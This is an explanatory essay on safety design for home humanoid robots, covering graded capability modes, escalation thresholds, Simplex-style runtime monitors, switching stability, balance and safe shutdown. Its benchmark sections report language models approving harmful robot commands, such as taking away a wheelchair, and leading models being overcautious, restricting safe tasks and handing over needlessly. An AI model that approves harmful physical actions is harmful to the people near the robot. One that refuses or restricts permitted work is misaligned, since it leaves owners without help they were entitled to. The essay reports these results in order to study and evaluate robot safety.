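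Some acts can't be undone, such as giving somebody the wrong tablets or letting go of a person on the stairs. Iyer and Babu put irreversible software actions in their highest risk class, and the same rule would suit robots. A gate is enough for folding towels, because the worst result is a badly folded towel. For medicine, a locked cupboard that the robot can't open protects against errors in both the planner and the gate.

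## Deciding when more capability is needed

A factory robot has to slow down as a person comes closer, so its capability falls as the danger rises. A robot with a low default can do the opposite, because it may need more speed, strength or initiative when somebody is hurt and lying within reach of its arms.

The two rules usually lead to the same behavior. If nobody is in and the home humanoid has a basket of laundry to carry, the low default lets it enter household work mode and the factory rule lets it walk at that mode's full speed. If a toddler wanders in while the robot is folding towels, the factory rule slows its arms, and the task doesn't require them to move fast. When the house is empty and the chores are done, the factory rule permits full speed but the low default keeps the robot in its chair. This difference is harmless because the factory rule doesn't require the robot to move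 at full speed.

The low default and the factory rule conflict when the owner falls in the bathroom. Under the low default, the robot should switch to emergency help, which has higher limits on speed and force, but under the factory rule it should barely move when it is half a metre from a person. The same conflict arises when a pan catches fire while somebody is standing at the stove.

The low default asks for enough capability, and the factory rule sets a ceiling. For each function $i$, let $n_i$ be the lowest setting that is enough for the situation, and let $c_i$ be the highest setting that is safe with people where they are. The robot can follow both rules by choosing $m_i = n_i$ whenever

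$$n_i \le c_i \quad \text{for every function } i$$

So the rules conflict over a function only when the situation requires more of it than is safe. For the fall in the bathroom, this is true of at most one function.

| Function | What the emergency needs | What is safe near the person | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Camera on, close attention | No physical limit | No |
| Planning and initiative | Assess the scene, call for help without a command | No physical limit | No |
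| Speed | Fast in the hall, slow in the bathroom | Fast in the hall, very slow beside her | No |
| Force | Very little to talk and call, a lot to lift | Very little | Only if the robot has to move her |

A robot with a separate setting for each function can therefore raise its perception and planning while it lowers its speed and force. These settings are enough for most of what would help in the first few minutes, such as asking the owner where it hurts, calling an ambulance and unlocking the front door. The robot should not lower its autonomy in this emergency unless a person is available to take over, although *Humanoid Factors*, the design framework with the guardrail layer, recommends lowering autonomy along with speed as risk rises.

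Extra perception and planning can also cause problems. A camera that switches on in the bathroom invades privacy, and a robot with more initiative can mistake a man doing yoga for someone who has collapsed and call an ambulance. Separate settings also don't resolve the case in the last row of the table. If the owner has to be moved, the robot must use more force while touching her, and somebody has to decide whether leaving her there is worse than the risk of injuring her.

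### What a low default gains and what it costs

For most of the day, a household robot has nothing to do that requires much strength or initiative. A software fault, an intruder or a misheard command can come at any time, and will usually do less damage if the robot is running at low capability by default. The drawbacks are that the robot may be too weak when somebody needs it, and that something can go wrong each time it changes mode.

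Nobody has measured these quantities for a home robot, but invented numbers can show which of them matter most. Suppose that a robot running permanently at its high setting causes one harm per 10,000 hours. Over 1,000 hours, its expected number of harms is 0.1. For a graded robot, the expected number is

$$E = r\,(f\,T_{\text{low}} + T_{\text{high}}) + n\,m\,h + k\,q$$

Here $r$ is the hourly rate of harm at the high setting, and $f$ is the fraction of that rate that remains at the low setting. $T_{\text{low}}$ and $T_{\text{high}}$ are the hours at each setting. The robot meets $n$ episodes that need escalation and misses a fraction $m$ of them, and each miss causes harm with probability $h$. The robot also makes $k$ transitions, each of which causes harm with probability $q$.

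Let the graded robot spend 980 hours at one fifth of the full rate and 20 hours at the full rate. It meets 40 episodes that need escalation, misses 5% of them, and each miss causes harm with probability 0.01. Before transitions, this gives

$$0.0001 \times (0.2 \times 980 + 20) + 40 \times 0.05 \times 0.01 = 0.0216 + 0.02 \approx 0.042$$

That is less than half of 0.1. The graded robot switches up 40 times and back down 40 times, so it keeps its advantage only if fewer than about 7 in 10,000 transitions cause harm. This margin shrinks quickly as the robot misses more of the situations that need greater capability.

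| Episodes missed | Expected harms before transitions | Harm per transition at which the advantage disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.042 | 7.3 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 0.062 | 4.8 in 10,000 |
| 20% | 0.102 | None, since it is already worse |

At 20%, the graded robot does worse even if it switches perfectly.

False alarms also matter, mostly because they add transitions. Ten false alarms for every real episode would add 400 needless switches up and 400 back down. If one transition in 10,000 causes harm, the expected number of harms with 5% of episodes missed rises from about 0.05 to 0.13, which makes the low default the worse option. A robot could avoid many of these switches by looking or asking a question before standing up.

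The calculation also counts all harms equally. A person who lies on the floor all night because the robot missed her fall may be much worse off than someone whose foot it bumped. If the graded robot misses 5% of episodes, and a harm from a missed episode is about four times as bad as an ordinary harm, its advantage disappears even with perfect switching.

In another respect, the numbers understate the case for the low default, because they leave out any episodes the always-high robot would miss. Even a strong robot can't help with a fall it hasn't noticed. If both robots would miss the same episodes, the misses cancel out, and the graded robot can tolerate nearly 10 harms per 10,000 transitions. This is a good reason to give the low mode the same perception as the high one.

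A miss also matters less if the higher mode would have failed anyway. If the higher mode would have succeeded in only half of the episodes, the graded robot can miss up to 39% of episodes before it does worse than an ungraded one. Current robots often have success rates this low. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026), a company blog post that compiles Google DeepMind's published results, gives a success rate of 45.7% for a humanoid picking things up from the floor. Helping a person up is much harder. A low default is easiest to justify for a robot that couldn't have helped much anyway, and the same miss rate will matter more as robots get better at helping.

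### Noticing a problem from a limited mode

A robot with graded modes has to recognise when its current mode isn't enough while still in that mode, possibly with only a small AI model running. Running a large model all day uses energy and, if the model is in a data centre, requires the robot to stream video out of the house.

*AEGIS* (2026) tested a robot control system with two separate policies, which are models that turn camera images into movements. One takes less compute to run, and the other is stronger. At every step, a probe reads the weaker policy's internal activations and estimates whether it is heading for failure. When the estimate crosses a threshold, the stronger policy takes over for that step. The system limits the number of takeovers in each episode.

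The system rescued 10.1% of the episodes that the low-compute policy would have failed. This was roughly twice what the same number of calls achieved without the probe, and a comparison with random triggers confirmed that the improvement came from choosing the right moments. But the stronger policy ran on 38% of steps, which is a lot for a system meant to run at reduced capability by default, and about nine in ten failures remained. Capping the number of calls is a sensible way to save computation, but it would be dangerous in a home if false alarms in the morning could use up the afternoon's allowance.

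Escalating late is also a bigger problem for robots than for chatbots. When a small language model passes a hard question to a larger one, the question doesn't change. *Know When to Escalate* (2026) points out that a robot's wrong action changes the situation the stronger system has to handle. If the robot switches to its higher mode only after dropping a glass, that mode starts with broken glass on the floor. The paper's solution is a critic, a separate component that decides which of two controllers is in charge and when to switch, including when to return control to the robot's local controller. A separate critic suits a robot that runs at low capability by default because the limited controller doesn't have to evaluate its own performance, but the critic has to run all the time.

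Checking commands for danger isn't enough, because many household hazards arise from harmless requests. For example, an owner might ask the robot to water the plants when there is an extension lead under the pots. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) argues that systems that monitor and block unsafe actions do badly in such cases. The danger comes from changes in the home, and a robot that halts leaves the task unfinished and may leave the hazard in place. Moving the lead and then watering the plants would be better, but this requires the robot to understand the scene.

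A smoke alarm or a pendant that the owner presses can raise the mode directly, even when the robot is running a very small model, because these triggers require almost no understanding. Suppose the robot's camera misses 10% of falls and the owner fails to press her pendant in half of all falls. If these failures are independent, the robot misses only 5% of falls. But they may well be correlated, since an owner who is knocked unconscious behind a shower curtain is hidden from the camera and can't press the pendant.

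### How well AI models judge physical danger

In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2025), Andrew Hundt, Rumaisa Azeem and colleagues at King's College London and Carnegie Mellon University asked language models whether a robot should carry out harmful commands. Every model approved at least one command that could cause serious harm, and most approved taking away a person's mobility aid, such as a wheelchair or cane. The study first appeared in 2024, so the models it tested are now several generations old.

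Refusing a bad command is only part of the problem. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, built the ASIMOV-2.0 benchmark to test whether models notice danger in the first place. It has three parts:

- 319 written scenarios based on injury records from American hospitals. In one, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model chooses the likely injury from four options, judges its severity, and predicts what a proposed action would do to the risk.
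- 287 generated videos, 5 to 10 seconds long, in which a safe scene becomes dangerous. The model identifies the risk and gives the last moment at which somebody could have prevented the injury.
- 164 images with a description of the robot's physical limits, such as a maximum load of 10 kg per arm. The model points to the objects that it may handle.

On the written scenarios, the best models of September 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1) identified the type of risk correctly 92.3% of the time on average. They were worse at judging actions, with top scores of 74% on whether an action was safe and 66% on how serious the risk would be afterwards. On video, accuracy at recognising risks fell by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5, but only modestly for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This drop is a concern for home robots, which work from a camera feed rather than written descriptions.

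Timing was even harder. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of the last moment to prevent an injury was within half a second of the human answer in 56% of the videos. Intervening half a second too late means that the person gets hurt. On the images, models broke the stated physical limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

The smaller models that a resting robot might run generally did worse. GPT-5-mini was 20% less accurate than GPT-5 at identifying risks and 19% less accurate at recognising severe ones. GPT-5-nano, which is even smaller, was only 5% and 17% less accurate than GPT-5 on the same tasks, so size doesn't fully explain the differences. Jindal and colleagues found that all the models did better with more time to reason, but a model that reasons for longer may answer too late to prevent an injury.

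#### Google DeepMind's robot model

In July 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2, a newer robotics model that interprets scenes and plans tasks while a separate model handles the movements. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model stops a humanoid when a person is nearby and lets it resume only when the area is clear. According to Utomo, DeepMind's own figures are as follows.

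| Model | Follows safety instructions | Human proximity test at 1 m |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |

ER 1.6's successor came out only about four months after it, so this is fast progress. It also shows that a model built for robots can be worse at robot safety than general-purpose models from about the same time.

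Even at 93%, the model can't serve as a proximity sensor. Its streaming version accepts one image per second, according to Utomo, and a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.6 m between images. The robot arm in the earlier example needed about 1 m of separation, including the allowances, so a person could reach the arm before the model received an image of her inside that distance. A dedicated sensor has to trigger the stop, leaving the model the slower task of working out what is going on.

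Google doesn't present the model as a safety device either. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids safety-critical use, including in healthcare or anywhere a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. This appears to exclude the emergency help mode. For the previous generation, Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes stopping for people as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

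Google DeepMind also released a benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, that comes closer to testing the decision a low default requires. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, it checks whether a model refuses tasks that break the robot's operating limits, triggers a protective stop when a person is too close or the hardware fails, withholds tasks that the movement model probably can't do, and asks for human help when something is unclear. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced the benchmark without giving scores. Eide and Holt call the benchmark necessary but insufficient, because it tests a model's behaviour but doesn't establish what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

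#### EmbodiSafety

The most detailed results on choosing a response come from a benchmark with 1,092 single-image tasks and 540 tasks that show a sequence of two to eight frames. The single-image tasks use only 351 different images, most of them paired with several instructions. Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*, give the model an instruction and ask it to choose one of six responses:

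- Proceed, if the task is safe as it stands.
- Refuse, if the goal is harmful.
- Clarify, if information is missing.
- Constrain, if the task is acceptable with explicit precautions.
- Recover, if something has gone wrong but the robot can put it right.
- Escalate, if safe handling needs a person.

The last two appear only in the sequences. "Escalate" here means handing over to a person, whereas a graded robot escalates by switching to a mode that allows more. Both require the model to detect that its current capabilities aren't enough.

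A decision counts as completely correct only if the model chooses the right response, identifies the actual risk and proposes a workable next step. For example, a model that slows down a handover must also identify that the knife is pointing at the recipient. GPT-5 grades the explanations and proposed actions, and it agreed with human graders about 93% of the time.

| Model | Completely correct, images | Completely correct, sequences | Proceeded when it shouldn't, sequences | Restricted a safe task, sequences | Didn't hand over when a person was needed |
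|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 61.5% | 3.4% | 42.1% | 9.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.8% | 57.2% | 7.0% | 26.3% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 51.5% | 52.8% | 10.2% | 31.6% | 15.1% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 24.1% | 26.9% | 22.1% | 22.8% | 90.6% |
| RoboBrain2.0-7B | 19.6% | 9.6% | 88.3% | 1.8% | 92.5% |

The leading models have largely stopped accepting harmful requests. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted none of the harmful requests in the sequences, and GPT-6 Astra accepted about 1%. Their typical mistake is now excessive caution, which in a home means a robot that keeps asking unnecessary questions. Small open models, including some built specifically for robots, are much more dangerous. RoboBrain2.0-7B went ahead with 83.5% of the harmful requests in the sequences.

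The last column is the closest match to the miss rate in the invented example, where the low default does clearly better at 5% and worse at 20%. The two best models each missed 5 of only 53 cases (9.4%), so their true rates could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 20%, which is too wide a range to tell whether the low default would do better. The test scenes are also generated videos of unusual hazards, and ordinary falls in a familiar bathroom may be easier or harder to recognise. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B tried to fix the problem itself in 84.9% of the cases that needed a person, which is clearly too high for the low default to do better.

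Cui and colleagues show that training can nearly eliminate misses but can also make a model overcautious. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on examples of safe decisions. After training, it never tried to recover by itself when a person was needed, but it handed over 55.6% of the situations it could have recovered from, up from 7.1%. It also restricted 71.9% of safe tasks. In a graded robot, errors like these would be false alarms, and the earlier calculation shows how quickly those can cancel the benefit.

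GPT-5.6 Sol did better when it had earlier images, getting 57.4% of the sequences completely right with all the frames and 43.1% with only the latest one. If a resting robot wakes its large model only when a small one raises an alarm, the large model may see a woman on the bathroom floor without having seen whether she fell or sat down to look for an earring. The low mode should therefore keep the last minute or so of video on the robot, overwrite it continuously, and pass it to the large model only after an alarm. This reduces privacy slightly but could make the robot much more accurate.

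Even when GPT-6 Astra correctly identified that a task in the sequences needed precautions and what the risk was, its proposed handling failed 27.1% of the time. A robot that switches to the right mode because it has correctly identified a risk could therefore still handle the task badly.

### How sure the robot should be

A robot will rarely be certain that it needs more capability, so it needs a threshold. A simple way to set one is to compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. If $p$ is the probability that a step is necessary, the robot should take the step when the expected cost of leaving it out is greater than the expected cost of taking it for nothing:

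$$p\,C_{\text{miss}} > (1-p)\,C_{\text{false}} \quad\text{so}\quad p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

Suppose the microphone picks up a thud in the bathroom. If we assign a penalty of 200 to a missed emergency and invented penalties to each step, the thresholds for the steps are very different.

| Step | Cost if nothing is wrong | Probability of an emergency needed |
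|---|---|---|
| Ask through the door | 2 | 1% |
| Go in and look | 5 | 2.4% |
| Call an ambulance | 30 | 13% |
| Move the person | 600 | 75% |

A single threshold for entering emergency help would be wrong for at least three of these. Set at 13%, it would keep the robot from asking a harmless question, and it would let it drag a woman out of the shower on weak evidence. A better mode would start with the cheap steps, which also provide evidence for the expensive ones. (A real designer would estimate the cost of a miss separately for each step, since failing to ask is less serious if the robot is about to call an ambulance anyway.)

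Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, develop a related idea for AI agents in companies and other institutions. They define a delegation envelope, a set of actions that an agent may take without asking. An action belongs to it if the agent has understood the request, its evidence is acceptable, its method is permitted and it has the authority to act. Because an agent can't be certain of all this, the probability that all four conditions hold must reach a threshold that depends on the severity of the action:

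$$\Pr(\text{all four conditions hold for } a) \ge \alpha(R(a))$$

$R(a)$ is the severity of action $a$, and the threshold $\alpha$ never falls as severity rises. The agent acts if the action is inside the envelope, asks if it is at the boundary, and hands the decision to somebody or does nothing if it is outside. For example, an agent may rebook a domestic flight in the same cabin if the fare rises by no more than $200. It asks if the increase is close to that limit, and needs approval for any international rebooking.

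The envelope could let a home robot fetch a glass of water on a fairly confident guess about what its owner mumbled, but require near certainty before it brought her medicine. Armesto and Kolb also point out that steps which are acceptable separately may be unacceptable in sequence. A robot may carry a hot pan, and it may walk past a child, but it shouldn't carry the pan past the child. A mode that checks each skill separately would allow that combination.

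They describe their work as a conceptual framework and report no tests of it. Its main weakness for a robot is that it rates only the severity of actions and always treats doing nothing as safe. That is reasonable for flights, but someone bleeding on the kitchen floor gets worse while the robot waits to be sure, and the actions that would help most are among those rated severe, which require the most confidence. The threshold should therefore also depend on the harm done by waiting, which the simpler formula includes as $C_{\text{miss}}$.

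All such thresholds depend on the robot's probability estimates being reasonably accurate. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested this for language models, using recorded human decisions in five areas, from loan approval to autonomous driving. The models' confidence thresholds for acting varied widely, and neither size nor architecture predicted the differences. The models also misjudged their own accuracy, in ways that varied from model to model. If a robot estimates a 2% chance of an emergency whenever the true chance is 20%, a rule to call an ambulance at 13% will never trigger in those cases.

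Changing the instructions helped mainly with reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju recommend measuring each model's behaviour before deployment and training it to reason explicitly about uncertainty and costs. A robot manufacturer that replaces the model in an update should therefore measure the thresholds again, because the new model may be better at recognising falls and still call for help less often.

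### Separate thresholds for going up and coming down

A robot that uses a single threshold can switch back and forth between modes when its estimates are close to that threshold. Suppose it enters a higher mode whenever it estimates at least a 60% chance that it needs to, and leaves the mode whenever the estimate is lower. If successive estimates are 55%, 62%, 57%, 63%, 58% and 61%, it changes mode five times, though little has happened. Each change carries the risk of a transition, and the switching would be very irritating to watch.

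Thermostats avoid this by switching the heating on at one temperature and off at a higher one, and a robot can also use two thresholds. If it enters the higher mode when its estimate reaches 60% and leaves only when the estimate falls below 30%, the same estimates cause one change. The robot could also wait until the estimate has stayed below 30% for a minute, so that one blurred image doesn't end the mode. It would then spend more time in the higher mode, but in the invented example an extra hour there adds only 0.00008 expected harms. If one transition in 10,000 causes harm, avoiding a transition prevents 0.0001 expected harms, which is more than the extra hour adds.

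The stop-and-resume behaviour that Hansen and Xu report needs the same gap. If the robot stops when a person is within 1 m and resumes at 1.01 m, its arm will repeatedly stop and start as a cook shifts her weight at the counter. Resuming at 1.5 m would prevent this.

How quickly a robot should raise or lower a capability depends on the function. Speed and force should fall immediately when a person comes close and rise slowly after the person leaves, because an unnecessary reduction only delays the task. Perception should rise at the first sign of trouble, such as a thud, and fall only when the robot has good evidence that nothing is wrong. A single mode switch with one pair of thresholds can't do both, which is another reason to set the functions separately.

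To return to a lower mode, the robot must also detect that the need has passed. For a chore, this means detecting whether the job is finished. Hansen and Xu tested Gemini Robotics ER 2 on sorting video frames into five bands of progress, from just started to nearly done, and it was right 57.4% of the time. That beat the other models in the test, but a robot with this accuracy will sometimes return to rest with the washing still in the machine. An emergency has no such measure of progress. A woman who has fallen and broken her hip may believe she is fine and say so, so the robot should keep watching and leave the call open for a while after she tells it to go away.

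## Changing mode while the robot is moving

A robot usually changes mode while it is moving. Each mode runs a controller, a program that turns the robot's position and speed into commands for its motors. Switching from one controller to another can make the robot fall, even if each controller is safe on its own.

A single switch between modes can make a robot fall if it happens at the wrong moment. Suppose one controller makes the robot walk and another makes it stand still. If the standing controller takes over in mid-stride, when the robot's weight is well ahead of its foot, the robot falls, even though the same controller could have kept it upright if it had started from standing.

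Repeated switching can also make a robot fall, even if no single switch would. In a toy example, a robot leans $x$ centimetres forwards and $y$ centimetres sideways, and its controller changes both numbers once per step:

$$\text{A: } (x, y) \to (2y,\, 0) \qquad\qquad \text{B: } (x, y) \to (0,\, 2x)$$

Controller A or B, used alone, removes any lean within two steps. If the robot starts with a lean of 1 cm in each direction, A leaves a forward lean of 2 cm after one step and none after two. But if the robot alternates between A and B at every step, the lean grows from 2 cm to 4, 8 and 16 cm, because each switch comes just before the running controller would have removed it. Keeping each controller for at least two steps prevents this.

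### The Simplex architecture

A single switch is safe only if the robot's state (its posture, position and speeds) lies in the new controller's region of attraction, the set of states from which that controller is sure to bring the robot back to a safe condition. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, in which the robot must also stay within its safety limits on the way. If the controller would restore the robot's balance by swinging an arm through the place where somebody is standing, the robot's state would meet the ordinary definition but not the stricter one.

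The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s for upgrading control software on a running machine, is built around this region. It has a capable controller that nobody has proved safe, a simpler fallback controller that engineers understand well, and a monitor that decides which of them is in charge. In a home humanoid, the capable controller might be a learned model that carries the laundry, and the fallback might stop walking and stand with both feet on the floor. Many times a second, the system goes through these steps:

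1. The capable controller proposes a motor command.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the command would lead to.
3. If that state is inside the fallback's region of attraction, the robot carries out the command and the cycle starts again.
4. If it isn't, the monitor discards the command and puts the fallback in charge. The robot is still inside the region at this point, because the monitor checked its present state one cycle earlier.
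5. Once the robot has recovered, the monitor may hand control back.

This design suits learned models because it doesn't require proving anything about the capable controller. But the fallback has to be trustworthy, and engineers need a good estimate of its region of attraction. If the estimate is too large, the monitor switches too late, and if it is too small, the fallback keeps interrupting the robot when it is in no danger.

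The monitor also catches only the failures it checks for. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, simulated a car whose planner issued faulty commands, such as to skip a required checkpoint or enter a restricted area. A Simplex monitor that checked only for driving hazards detected none of these faults in 108 runs, and the car completed 44% of its missions, the same as with no monitor. A monitor that also predicted whether the car could still complete its mission raised this to 73%, though its detection rate was only 59%. Similarly, a home robot whose monitor checks only balance could stop safely in the hall while the bath it was running overflows.

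### How often a robot can switch

Engineers usually prove that a controller is stable by finding a Lyapunov function, a number that behaves like stored energy. It is zero when the robot is at rest in its target position and positive otherwise, and it falls while the controller runs. Each mode can have its own function, so the number may jump when the mode changes, even though the robot hasn't moved in that instant.

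Let $\lambda$ be the rate at which the function falls within a mode. Let $\mu$ be the largest factor by which one mode's function can exceed another's in the same state, a comparison that *Stabilizing switching signals for switched linear systems* (2013) describes as standard in this theory. If the robot stays in a mode for $\tau$ seconds and then switches, the number changes by a factor of at most $\mu e^{-\lambda\tau}$. It shrinks overall if this factor is below 1, so

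$$\tau > \frac{\ln \mu}{\lambda}$$

The time between switches is the dwell time. With $\mu = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.5$ per second, it has to exceed about 1.4 s. (Some publications, such as *Stability of switched linear hyperbolic systems by Lyapunov techniques (full version)* (2013), put $2\nu$ in place of $\lambda$. Anyone who mistakes $\nu$ for $\lambda$ gets a dwell time twice as long as necessary.)

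*Adaptive Control* (2024) shows that if every mode of a linear system is stable by itself, there is always a minimum dwell time (the time spent in a mode before switching) that makes the switching stable. In the toy example, this minimum is two steps.

The bound also works for the average dwell time, which lets a robot switch quickly now and then if it makes up for this later. According to *Linear Programming based Lower Bounds on Average Dwell-Time via Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (2023), a robot has average dwell time $\tau_a$ if the number of switches between any two times $s$ and $t$ satisfies

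$$N(t, s) \le N_0 + \frac{t - s}{\tau_a}$$

The constant $N_0$ limits how many switches can occur in a burst. With $N_0 = 5$ and $\mu = 2$, five switches in quick succession can multiply the Lyapunov function by 32. If the function grows with the square of the robot's lean, the lean could become nearly six times as large before it starts to shrink. This still meets the mathematical definition of stability because the robot in the model always recovers, but a real robot would fall over.

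Some results for minimum dwell time do not hold for average dwell time. *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Della Rossa and Tanwani, 2024) gives a counterexample in which stability is guaranteed if every stay in a mode lasts at least a certain time, but not if only the average stay does.

A home humanoid that changes its operating mode 20 times a day would easily meet a 1.4-second average. The bound matters more for fast switching within a mode, for example between walking and stopping while a child runs in and out of range. Separate thresholds for stopping and resuming already help in that case. The theorem also assumes that all modes settle at the same point of rest. Sitting and standing settle at different points, and walking has no point of rest, so the formula doesn't directly apply to a home humanoid's modes.

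### Why legs make it harder

If a slow wheeled robot has no working controller for a third of a second, it usually just rolls on a little. A humanoid starts to topple. The simplest model treats it as an upside-down pendulum, with all its mass at a height $h$ above the floor. If the mass is a horizontal distance $x$ ahead of the point where the foot presses on the floor, gravity accelerates it further away:

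$$\ddot{x} = \frac{g}{h}\,x = \omega^2 x, \qquad \omega = \sqrt{\frac{g}{h}}$$

For a height of 1 m, $\omega$ is about 3.13 per second. The speed $v$ of the mass matters as well as its position, and roboticists combine the two into one balance offset:

$$b = x + \frac{v}{\omega}, \qquad b(t) = b(0)\,e^{\omega t}$$

The offset marks the capture point, where the foot must press for the robot to come to rest above it. If nothing corrects the offset, it grows exponentially. In the table, the mass starts at rest 5 cm ahead of the pressure point.

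| Time without correction | Balance offset | Position of the mass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 5.0 cm | 5.0 cm |
| 0.1 s | 6.8 cm | 5.2 cm |
| 0.2 s | 9.4 cm | 6.0 cm |
| 0.3 s | 12.8 cm | 7.4 cm |
| 0.5 s | 23.9 cm | 12.5 cm |

Suppose the robot's toes reach 12 cm ahead of the original pressure point. While the offset is less than that, the robot can recover on the spot by pressing down with its toes. The offset passes 12 cm after about 0.28 s, and the robot then has to take a step. It can therefore recover on the spot after a 0.2 s switch, but not after a 0.3 s switch. If the new mode can't step, the slower switch causes a fall that neither controller would have caused alone.

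The mass has moved only 2.4 cm in those 0.3 s, so a monitor that tracks position but not speed would detect little wrong. The model leaves out the hips and arms, which a robot can swing to keep its balance, but it shows roughly how little time there is. In 2025, the IEEE's study group on humanoids listed stability among the main gaps in existing standards, along with the classification of humanoids and their interaction with people.

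### Shutting down a humanoid

The most drastic mode change is a shutdown, which can itself be dangerous for a legged robot. UBTECH's *Precautions*, part of the manual for a research humanoid, warns that a button on the remote control freezes all the joints, so a standing robot can't balance without support. It also tells users to press this button immediately if they lose control of the robot's movements, and to cut the power with an emergency stop on the robot's back if that doesn't work. The emergency stop is also listed among the operations that can make an unsupported robot fall. A low battery can also make it fall by triggering an automatic shutdown.

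These warnings are reasonable for a laboratory, where the robot can hang from a protective stand. A living room has no stand, and the robot could fall on anyone who reaches for the button on its back.

A humanoid needs an emergency stop that keeps its balance controller running until the robot reaches a stable pose. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) defines a "safe-stoppable envelope" as the set of states from which a fixed fallback controller can reliably bring the robot to such a pose without a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint pushed past its limit. The method trains a neural network to detect whether the robot is inside the envelope, so that the robot can stay there whenever somebody might press the emergency stop.

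A running robot can't always stop upright, because both its feet may be off the ground. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) describes a system that chooses between an upright stop and a controlled fall. One network estimates the probability that a stop will succeed, and another estimates from the robot's physical state whether it can still reach a stable stand. The system combines the two estimates over a short window before it decides, so that one odd reading doesn't trigger a fall.

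In simulation, a Unitree G1 humanoid stopped successfully from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states, taken from recorded human movements outside its training set. When the system judged that the robot could stop, it was right 99.78% of the time. These are good results, but the other 3.6% amounts to about 6,500 failures, some of which perhaps no controller could have prevented, and the simulation included no people. The robot's controlled fall only damped the motion of its joints.

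Robots can fall more carefully. *SafeFall* (2025) describes a method that, when tested on a real G1, reduced peak joint torques by 78.4% and contact forces by 68.3%, and prevented all damage to the sensors. But the method is designed to protect the robot. The fall that best protects an expensive camera might land the robot on a toddler, and a home robot would have to weigh those outcomes very differently.

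The German company Neura Robotics considers bystanders in how its 4NE1 humanoid, which weighs about 80 kg, responds to faults. In Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*, the company's founder says that after a fault such as an unresponsive knee, the robot first tries to regain its balance, and collapses onto itself if it can't. That should reduce the area in which it can hit somebody, but the article includes no measurements of how reliably it works.

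#### How strict the rule should be

These designs reflect different views on how strictly a standard should regulate safe shutdown. A strict rule would require a humanoid to stay in states from which it can stop upright. This would rule out running and perhaps some fast recovery steps, and manufacturers would object that it forbids much of what legs are good for. A more lenient rule would accept a controlled fall if the robot limits the damage. This would allow faster robots, but the standard would have to define "controlled" in a way that accounts for people nearby, since nobody can guarantee that the space beside the robot will be empty.

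For a home robot with a low default mode, the strict rule seems right for every mode except perhaps emergency help. Carrying laundry doesn't require running, so the robot loses very little by avoiding states from which it can't stop. A factory that fences off its robots has more reason to accept falls.

ISO 25785-1, a planned standard for robots that need active control to stay upright, might settle the question for industry. According to the original proposal, hosted by the British standards body BSI, a new standard is necessary because the one for driverless industrial trucks excludes such robots, the one for industrial robots doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots doesn't cover factories. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, gave the timetable in February 2026. According to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO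 국제표준 논의 본격화*, the work received formal approval in May 2025, involves more than 120 experts from 17 countries, and should lead to publication around May 2028. Franklin identified falls after a loss of power as one of the new hazards the standard must address.

By June 2026 the project had moved from January's working draft to a committee draft, which ISO listed as under review. A parallel European project began in January 2026. It excludes some uses, such as carrying molten metal or acids, according to DIN, the German standards body.

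Both projects cover industrial use, not the home, and Franklin says the drafters are trying not to overlap with the service-robot standard, ISO 13482. Homes may still benefit, since a manufacturer that develops a certified stop for its factory humanoid can put it in the domestic version. A separate international standard for legged service robots is already out, according to iXBT's *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (2026), but its tests measure how well robots move on stairs, slopes and obstacles, so a robot could do well on them and still fall over when somebody presses stop.

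### Building the safe region at runtime

A fallback's region of attraction depends on conditions such as the floor. A robot can recover from a bigger stumble on carpet than on a wet floor, so a single region that is safe on every floor is smaller than it needs to be on most of them. In October 2026, Jäger and colleagues published a way to adjust the region to current conditions and to choose among several fallbacks.

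They tested it on a wheeled delivery robot that had to stay within 1 m of a path, as it would on a pavement. The relevant condition was the path's curvature. Before deployment, they divided the possible curvatures into narrow ranges and worked out a safe region for each in two stages.

- The first stage finds a small core region in which the fallback steadily shrinks any error, whatever the curvature.
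- The second stage divides the remaining states into cells. For each cell, it calculates a tube that contains every path the robot could take from there under the fallback. If the whole tube stays within 1 m of the path and ends in the core, the cell is safe. If not, the method splits the cell and tries again, down to a minimum size.

While the robot drives, the monitor estimates which curvatures lie ahead and keeps only the states that are safe for all of them. On a gentle bend, it can ignore the limits that sharp corners would impose. Each decision takes 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, out of a 50 ms control cycle.

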